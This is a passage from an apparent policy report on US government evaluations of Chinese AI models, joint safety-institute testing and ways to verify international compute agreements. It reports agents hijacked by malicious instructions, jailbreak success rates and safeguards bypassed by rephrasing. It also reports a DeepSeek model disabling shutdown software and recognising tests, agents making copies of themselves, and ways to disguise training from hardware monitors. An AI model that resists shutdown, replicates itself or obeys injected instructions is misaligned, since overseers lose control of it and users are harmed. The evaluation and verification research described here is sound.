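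| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9, of which 2 were not public | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9, of which 1 was not public | Level with GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with UK AISI) | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | 2, both on hacking | Well behind the leaders, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

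The first report covered security and politics as well as ability. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

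NIST also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were fairly low. On one set of questions, 5 percent of V3.1's English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese answers agreed with such narratives, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

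The results for Kimi K2 Thinking depended even more on language. CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. A foreign institute that tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

CAISI's summary of its Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation was more negative than the scores justified. CAISI called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. But Kimi scored 50.5 percent on CVE-Bench, one of the two hacking tests, compared with 36.7 percent for V3.1, and the two models tied on the other. Kimi also narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi second in the world, just behind GPT-5, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). CAISI published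 the full scores, so readers could compare them with the summary.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

To turn many test scores into one measure of ability, CAISI (2026) used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for comparing students who sit the same exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

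CAISI estimated both sets of numbers from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then rescaled the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76 percent chance and GPT-5.5 a 93 percent chance. The estimated lag comes from comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5, which was close to it in ability and about eight months old.

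According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performed as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The scores on individual tests, in percent, show where the disagreement is.

| Test | Who has the tasks | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Anyone | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | CAISI | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
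| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | The ARC Prize Foundation and a few others | 46 | No result | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Anyone | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | Anyone | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Anyone | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| Three mathematics tests | Anyone | 96 to 97 | 90 to 93 | 92 to 95 | 96 to 100 |

V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the first three tests. On the other six, it is ahead or no more than five points behind. The gap therefore depends mostly on those first three tests, two of which outsiders cannot freely inspect. It also depends on CAISI's decision to weight its five fields equally, which made a single puzzle test count as much as all the mathematics tests combined.

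CAISI reports that it chose its tests before it saw the results, which counts against the suspicion that it picked tests on which American models do well. So does V4 Pro's win over Opus 4.6 on public mathematics tests that CAISI built. V4 Pro scored 74 percent on SWE-Bench but 44 percent on PortBench, and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, dropped just as far. DeepSeek may have trained its model for the public tests, but the likelier explanation for both drops is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models from middling ones better.

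Critics also questioned whether the American lead is growing, as CAISI's chart shows. Artificial Analysis's index shows a roughly constant lead, and The Decoder suspected CAISI of having a political agenda. But CAISI's next report showed a smaller gap, with GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and about four months behind in hacking, judging by the release dates of the American models that GLM-5.2 matched. An agency that only wanted to show a growing lead would probably not have published that result. The two reports are not fully comparable, because the second left out ARC-AGI-2.

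### How evenly CAISI treated the models

CAISI made a reasonable effort to get good results from Chinese models. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff used the developer's recommended settings and first reproduced two of the developer's own scores to rule out mistakes. For the mathematics tests, they also used a special prompt from Z.ai, which a tester looking for a low score could easily have left out. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

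None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused when the testers gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack.

In the comparison of safeguards, the American models ran with the filters that their companies add for customers, while the Chinese models ran without added filters, as they would if someone downloaded the weights. The results are a fair guide for a business deciding which model to run on its own servers, but they do not establish that Z.ai's own service is less safe than Anthropic's. CAISI warns that tests of the Chinese companies' services might give different results.

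In the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with those filters turned off. The public cannot get these versions, so outsiders would struggle to repeat the tests of the American models even if they had every task.

### "Adversary AI"

The US government presented the first DeepSeek report as a victory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI evaluated DeepSeek because Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 required it to study Chinese models.

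Reactions to the report mostly reflected what readers already believed. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a political hit piece and objected that it contained no evidence of back doors, spyware or stolen data. That objection is a fair reply to Lutnick's conclusion about dependence on foreign AI, but it does not refute the report's measurements, since a model can be easy to hijack without containing a back door.

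Lutnick's words did not change any score, but they gave skeptical readers reason to ask whether CAISI would have published the report if DeepSeek had won. The later reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 have no such statement from a minister, and they include results favorable to the Chinese models. For example, the first report found that an American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but the 2026 report found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

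The institute's official purpose still invites suspicion. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page of the same title lists among the center's tasks assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A Chinese developer would reasonably hesitate to accept the center as a neutral evaluator.

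### When the reports stopped

In June 2026 the Trump administration told CAISI to pause its public reports while officials carried out the president's new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited The Wall Street Journal. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing. Budd (2026) argued that its work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

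The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports still came out in July. But in a letter to Lutnick, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China complained that CAISI no longer published results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, and asked why two directors had left within months (Khanna, 2026). By November the institute had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent head and was reporting informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

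Some work on testing methods continues in public. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps its users. In October the company Scale AI released a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

The pause gives foreign readers reason to doubt the earlier reports too, because officials may also have chosen which of those results to publish. CAISI could reduce this doubt by announcing each test before it starts and later saying whether it was completed, even if the findings had to stay secret.

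### Chinese tests

China's government seems not to have published a rebuttal of CAISI's scores or a comparable test of a leading American model, but Chinese research institutions have tested American models. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI agents using Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 had made separate running copies of themselves in half of their trials, and agents using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had done so in 90 percent. In July 2025, the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested American and Chinese models for the same dangers and concluded that none had crossed its red lines. Both studies are easier for Americans to believe because neither made the Chinese models look safer.

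The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, tests Chinese models. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), and rated nine of them medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT's tests have found high risks but that most of the results it reports are anonymous. Foreign governments therefore cannot match most ratings to specific models and check them.

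A private Chinese group has been more open. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published results from 34 tests of a named DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. This fell to 2 percent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun said it had received no money, computing power or special access from DeepSeek, and warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Because Fangcun is also Chinese, its criticism of DeepSeek is harder to dismiss as rivalry than CAISI's.

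### The international network's joint exercises

The network of AI safety institutes has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. It develops shared testing methods, so it has mainly used its exercises to examine the tests rather than rank the models.

In the November 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, on whether it made up facts when answering from a given text, and on its performance in several languages. They found that the results could change with small differences in method and with the techniques engineers use to reduce the computing power a model needs. The three teams were on friendly terms and had the same model, so their disagreements could be explained without deceit or a different version of the model.

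CAISI's later reports suggest how large such effects can be. Z.ai's prompt alone raised mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent. CAISI also tends to get lower scores than other testers on SWE-Bench Verified, probably because its instructions, tools and computing budgets differ. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on the hacking test ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24 percent in the joint report with Britain two weeks later. A gap of a few points between reports may therefore result from differences in testing rather than in the models.

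In early 2025 Singapore led a second exercise on two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2. Teams from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and Britain translated more than 6,000 prompts, which covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The ten languages included English, Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.

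The safeguards were stronger in some languages, and against some types of harm, than others. The reliability of the scoring also varied by language and type of harm, because the grades an AI model gave the answers sometimes differed from those of human reviewers. The teams also learned that a literal translation can miss what makes a request harmful in a particular culture. An institute with few speakers of a language cannot easily find such mistakes, so countries without frontier models can contribute by helping to find them.

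The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain led the work on hacking. The teams used both open-weight and closed models and focused more on how to run the tests than on the scores. The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises do not include the United States. Its most prominent joint test since then has been a test of Chinese AI with Britain as the only partner.

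### Britain and America test Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their findings on 23 July, so they had to test a hosted version. Moonshot was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The two institutes said only that the way Kimi K3 was hosted had limited which tests they could run.

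*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on two tests. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

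Kimi K3 took over the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying to attack. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected targets. A government deciding how soon to warn small businesses may find this result more useful than knowing how far Kimi K3 trails the leading models.

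British participation makes the report more believable to other countries, because CAISI could not have changed the findings on its own. The British institute also has about eight times CAISI's budget, so it can run its own tests. Chinese officials may be less persuaded, since Britain is an American ally and shares much of its intelligence with Washington.

### Decisions and belief

Neither kind of test has clearly changed a decision about a particular model. A year after CAISI warned about DeepSeek, the company's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the week after its release, according to Fangcun. The American coding company Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one, The Decoder reported. These customers may have thought the lower price was worth the risk, or added their own protections. Others may have stayed away, but companies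 seldom announce that they rejected a model.

The network's exercises changed how governments test AI models. Each exercise covered harder problems than the last, and the network has since published a list of key practices and open questions.

CAISI's findings have persuaded some people who had reason to distrust the Trump administration. Khanna criticised the administration's treatment of CAISI but relied on the Kimi K3 report in the same letter. He and Budd disagree about much else, but both consider China a strategic rival, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether a Chinese official would believe the findings.

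Some leading Chinese developers agree that their country is behind. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put China's chance of overtaking the United States within three to five years at 20 percent, according to *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (Colville, 2026). Lin mentioned the chip shortage, which gives Chinese companies some reason to stress their difficulties. Lin spoke before CAISI tested V4 Pro, so the remark supports the existence of a lag but not the eight-month figure. No prominent Chinese official or developer seems to have publicly accepted that figure.

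The network's findings met little resistance or scepticism, but the participants were partners, and no government stood to lose much if Llama or Gemma did badly. Singapore, for example, could set a harder trial by repeating the public part of CAISI's V4 Pro test and letting DeepSeek comment on the set-up beforehand.

### Testing without permission

Open weights made most of CAISI's work possible. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on cloud servers they controlled. Z.ai therefore could not refuse the test, see the secret tasks or give the testers a specially prepared version.

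Independent researchers benefit too. Colville describes how a team from Berkeley and Google DeepMind used the Chinese models Qwen3 and Kimi K2 to study whether testers can get a model to reveal information it has learned to withhold. Researchers usually have to train such models themselves, but Chinese censorship had already produced realistic examples.

Tests on downloaded weights can also make a model look safer than it is. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place, but anyone with the weights can remove them. CAISI's refusal results therefore show only the minimum help an attacker could get. Refusals may be weak even when left in place. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, reported that UK AISI had got around DeepSeek's safeguards on hacking by asking again.

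Open weights mostly help American testers. Chinese testers can download Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss, but these are far from the best American models. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership. A Chinese institute that tested the latest Claude through an intermediary could break Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic might take the testing for another distillation campaign.

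This access to Chinese models could also end. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 closed, then announced in July 2026 that Qwen 3.8 would be open. Xi had just endorsed "open source and openness" at a conference in Shanghai, but ASPI notes that the slogan dates from 2017 and covers much more than releasing weights. If Chinese companies closed their best models, CAISI would need their permission to test them, as a Chinese institute now needs Anthropic's. The two governments would then have more equal reasons to negotiate access, but they would have less evidence about each other's models until they agreed.

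## Checking that a state keeps its AI commitments

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's call to keep AI under human control, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua, could be interpreted in many ways.

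Neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments also have to decide which operations count as major and how much the human must do. If an officer approves 200 AI-proposed targets in an hour, a human is involved in each decision but has an average of 18 seconds to make it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He fears that unless governments define which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

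Xi and President Joe Biden made a clearer promise earlier, in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that both governments put this in their written summaries. The promise covers a single decision that very few people can make, but it includes no way to check compliance either.

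The two governments could provide some evidence that they are keeping the Shenzhen understanding. They could publish the same text, list the decisions it covers and describe who must approve them. They could invite observers to an exercise in which an officer rejects an AI system's advice. Each military could also keep a log of approvals and publish a daily hash of it. But a dishonest government could stage the exercise or have officers sign whatever the system proposed, and either side could change its software the next day. For now the understanding is a statement of intent, useful mainly because each government can cite it to its own officers.

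Limits on building and running frontier models are easier to check, because the work needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and many employees.

### Declared and undeclared work

Suppose two states agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10^26 operations without giving notice and passing certain tests. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide checking such a rule into four tasks. A verifier must confirm that the models trained with a state's declared computing were trained as claimed and have the required properties, such as a passing test score. The verifier must also confirm that known data centres do no undeclared computing and that there are no hidden data centres.

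Verification starts with a declaration, in which the state would list its AI chips, their locations and the jobs they run. To protect its secrets, a company could declare a hash of each job's code, data and weights, and show the originals only if a verifier selects that job.

Limits on deployment are harder to check than limits on training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest keeping a model's weights inside one well-guarded data centre and monitoring that centre. This can't work for open-weight models, so rules about them have to apply before release.

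### Finding the chips

Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that no one removes any. Scher and Thiergart say governments could begin immediately if they were willing to admit inspectors. A rival would learn from the inspections how much computing power the state has and something about the security of its buildings.

Chips could also reveal their approximate location by responding to signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres from the server. However, anyone who extracts the chip's secret signing key can fake its location. Most existing chips would have to be replaced or given an extra processor to use this method.

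New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). None of these companies is Chinese. Bessent said that China was buying few American chips while it tried to build its own supply. A register that began in Taiwan would miss chips made in China unless China opened its factories too.

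Many AI chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to specific companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. After further tracing, about a million chips might still be unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each.

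Satellites can find the largest clusters. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs a conspicuous amount of cooling equipment for a building its size. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. A program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in a test sample and missed all four below it. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it assumed that nobody was hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately conceal sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

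### Watching power, networks and chips

A verifier who knows where the chips are still has to find out what they are being used for. An ordinary power meter gives little help with this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation, financial modelling or other heavy computing.

Finer measurements reveal more. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one chip and recorded the current many thousands of times a second. He trained a detector on recordings of work that an operator might declare, such as answering users' questions, so that it would flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second stretches of forbidden training, even when the operator tried to disguise it. It also caught all 188 short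 bursts of training that alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds.

The result is promising, but it comes from one chip and a small model, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. Kimpson also found a serious weakness, which is that the detector can learn to accept secret training if the operator runs it while the verifier makes the initial recordings. The detector can then miss such training later without any sign of a problem. Verifiers would therefore need more access at the start, to control what runs during those recordings.

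False alarms would also multiply as more chips were monitored. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate per chip, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. A practical system would have to look for the same pattern across many chips before alerting anyone.

Network monitoring can be more or less intrusive. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world so that a verifier can later compare it with the declaration. Taps on the cables between chips would provide stronger evidence. But they would also intercept pieces of the model, so both sides would have to inspect the taps and make sure nobody could read the traffic directly.

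Limiting the network may be simpler than monitoring it. Scher and Thiergart favour letting a group of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything else. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full exchange is 2 terabytes and would take about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Ordinary text takes a tiny fraction of that, so the chips could still run a model that answers customers. Newer distributed training methods exchange less data and do so less often, which will make such limits harder to set.

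Chips can also record their own activity, and many already start up only with approved software. In principle, such records offer the clearest view of what a chip does, but Baker and colleagues warn of unsolved technical problems and severe security risks. One risk is that one side may not trust the supplier, as China distrusts Nvidia.

A proposed alternative is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure processor that sits next to an AI chip. It could compare the chip's memory with the job the operator declared, or control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described solutions in this area as proposed but not final.

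A device that can disconnect a chip can also be used to sabotage a rival's economy, so Baker and colleagues want more than one party to approve any enforcement action. An agreement could go further and use devices that only measure, leaving people to switch anything off.

### Sampling and re-running declared training

Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints. A verifier can pick a checkpoint at random, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and see whether the result matches the following checkpoint. Small rounding differences build up, so the two sides have to agree on how close the match must be.

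If 5 percent of a state's declared workloads break the rules, a verifier who checks 60 of them at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95^60). This assumes that the state has declared all its workloads and that the checks never miss a violation. If each check has only a four in five chance of detecting a violation, the overall chance falls to about 91 percent.

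A state may need only one forbidden run to produce a forbidden model, however. If that run is one of 1,000 declared workloads, a sample of 60 has a 6 percent chance of including it. The verifier should therefore sample chip-hours instead of workloads. A large run that uses 5 percent of all chip-hours then has the same 95 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 60, no matter how many small jobs the state also runs.

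Re-running takes a lot of computing power. Repeating just 1 percent of a run of 10^26 operations would keep 1,000 chips busy for about a month. It also reveals the most, because the computers need the developer's real code and data. Scher and Thiergart propose re-running in a data centre that both sides are confident will not leak, which they admit would be hard to achieve.

Verifiers also have to account for chip time that no declared job covers. At a realistic speed, 100,000 chips can carry out about 1.26 × 10^27 operations in a year. If declared jobs cover 92 percent of that, the remaining 8 percent is enough for a run of 10^26 operations. But an honest data centre could easily have a gap of that size because of repairs, idle time and failed jobs.

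### Employees and spies

Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If a secret project has 500 employees and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent. With 30 employees, the chance is 26 percent. Violations will probably become easier to hide from colleagues as AI does more of the research.

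The two countries also differ in how safely employees can speak out. In the United States, some laws protect AI workers who report serious dangers, although the OpenAI dismissals may have made employees there more cautious. A Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspector about an undeclared project could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. An agreement could require each government to authorise certain disclosures in advance, but engineers might not trust it to honour that authorisation.

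Intelligence gathering is the only one of the six layers that does not need the other state's permission. The evidence is hard to use in public because showing it may reveal how the agencies got it. The American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 also gave other governments good reason to ask for more than assurances.

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers, any of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own if fully developed. Declarations and site inspections support several of the layers.

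| Layer | Readiness | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Basic versions are common. Versions that could withstand a hostile state need years of work | Potentially everything the chip does, unless the analysis stays confidential |
| Network taps | Some could fit existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware | Traffic between chips, which includes parts of the model |
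| Power and other physical sensors, with re-running | Early experiments. Shared data centres for re-running do not yet exist | How heavily the chips are used, plus code and data if re-running leaks |
| Whistleblower programmes | Available now | Whatever the employee knows |
| Interviews | Available now | Research plans and the names of key staff |
| National intelligence | In use now | Whatever the spies find, with no agreed limit |

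Today's verification methods rely mostly on people and physical access, and the methods that would best protect secrets are the least ready. States signing a first agreement would therefore have to accept either more intrusion or less certainty than they would under a later one.

### How fast compute limits weaken

At the numerical precision common in training, an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Developers typically use around 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. The number of days that N chips need for a run of C operations is then

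C / (N × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400).

10,000 chips reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days, and 100,000 chips in about 29. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and the table assumes a factor of six.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Time for the same capability a year later | Two years later | Can satellites find the site? |
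|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 5 days | 19 hours | Yes, unless its owner hides it well |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 48 days | 8 days | Usually, if its owner makes no effort to hide it |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 16 months | 80 days | Rarely |
| 100 | 79 years | 13 years | 2 years | No |

Within two years, a site that satellites rarely find could complete in less than three months a training run that now takes 10,000 chips most of a year. A violator could also split a run across several small sites. But the most capable models at any given time will probably still need large clusters, so verification should stay effective longer against a state trying to take the lead than against one trying to match last year's best models.

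Existing proposals set very different limits. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would ban training runs above a certain size, with thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The strictest proposal would also monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100 chips.

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. This is a problem for the looser proposals, because a ban at 10^27 would not have stopped any of those models, some of which were among the most capable in the world. Kaplan's colleague McCandlish added that the July incident at Hugging Face escaped regulation because the rules relied on the 10^26 threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

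The simplest response is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for American regulation. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, so the advice is not obviously self-serving. But 1,000 chips can reach 10^25 FLOP in about 290 days. Enforcing an international agreement with that limit would require finding clusters so small that satellites mostly miss them, and the threshold would have to fall again as efficiency improved.

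Another reply is to limit a measure more closely tied to ability. OpenAI's Pachocki proposed pretraining loss, which at least reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies split text into units differently and train on different data, which makes their figures hard to compare. Loss also doesn't capture the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own curve in return, but warned that developers would rely more on reinforcement learning if a limit covered only pretraining. Badly designed rewards in reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task.

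IT之家 reported that Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, and embedded auditors. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor. Each of these would give a verifier better evidence of danger than a count of operations does, but each requires access to the model or the company, and a rival government is unlikely to get either soon.

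Barnett proposes restricting the research that makes training more efficient. This would slow the erosion at its source, but checking compliance would mean tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work, and a state could run a secret programme on a military site. The restrictions would also stop a good deal of useful science.

Monitoring chips is still worthwhile if inspectors use the compute figure to choose where to look and other evidence to decide what to do next. McCandlish himself considers computing power an important foundation of AI research. An agreement could count all the computing a company's chips do in a quarter, including experiments and reinforcement learning, and require capability tests above a certain total. A developer could not then avoid the tests by splitting its work into smaller runs.

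### Whether AI can be counted and capped

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, and that AI is not a weapon that can be counted this way. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". They consider chip time, model weights and engineering talent unsuited to inspections or caps.

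Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China would also gain if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind. As precedents, they cite Germany, which broke the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars while the other powers knew but lacked the will to respond, and the Soviet Union, which they say had an extremely poor record of keeping its agreements. They recommend that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools and know-how, and go as fast as possible.

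Their example of the brief and the phishing campaign is a strong argument against agreements about how states use AI, such as the Shenzhen understanding. It is much weaker against limits on training, because training needs far more chips for far longer. Their own policy depends on knowing where chips go, including those already sold. If allied governments can control the supply well enough to deny chips to China, they can also count a large share of the chips. Smuggling is a problem for both denying chips and counting them. The paper mentions three men whom Singapore charged in 2025 over servers containing restricted chips.

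Denying China chips takes less information than verifying a treaty. An exporter only has to know that a chip did not reach China, whereas a treaty inspector has to know what a chip inside China is doing. The objection that only one side would obey is a good reason to reject promises without checks, but it counts against verification only if checks cannot work, which is nearly the case today for methods that protect company secrets.

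Barnett draws the opposite conclusion from many of the same difficulties. He advises governments to act early, while the measures are cheap, because nobody is likely to know when the last chance to restrain AI has passed. He lists developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Governments could reverse some of these, such as refusing inspections or failing to punish violations. Others, such as the spread of chips to untracked places, are difficult to undo, and he considers it almost impossible to undo progress in algorithms or the release of a dangerous model.

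Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Uncertainty about the deadline could also be used to justify almost any restriction at any time. His case is strongest for steps that would be worth taking anyway, such as keeping a register of chips. Fist, Khan and colleagues reached a similar view on that point in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, although they are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm and want the United States to extend its lead over China. In August 2026 they recommended that the United States speed up work on verification technology for parties that distrust each other.

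Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart surveyed need years of research. If the computing needed to reach a given ability shrinks sixfold each year, what took 10,000 chips will take fewer than 50 after three years. Equipment designed for today's large clusters may therefore arrive too late to stop other states from reaching today's abilities. This supports Barnett's call to start soon, but it also supports Dodge and Hochberg's doubt that a treaty could hold for long. Building and testing the equipment commits neither government to signing anything, so it is a reasonable step even for a government that expects to refuse.

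### After a suspected breach

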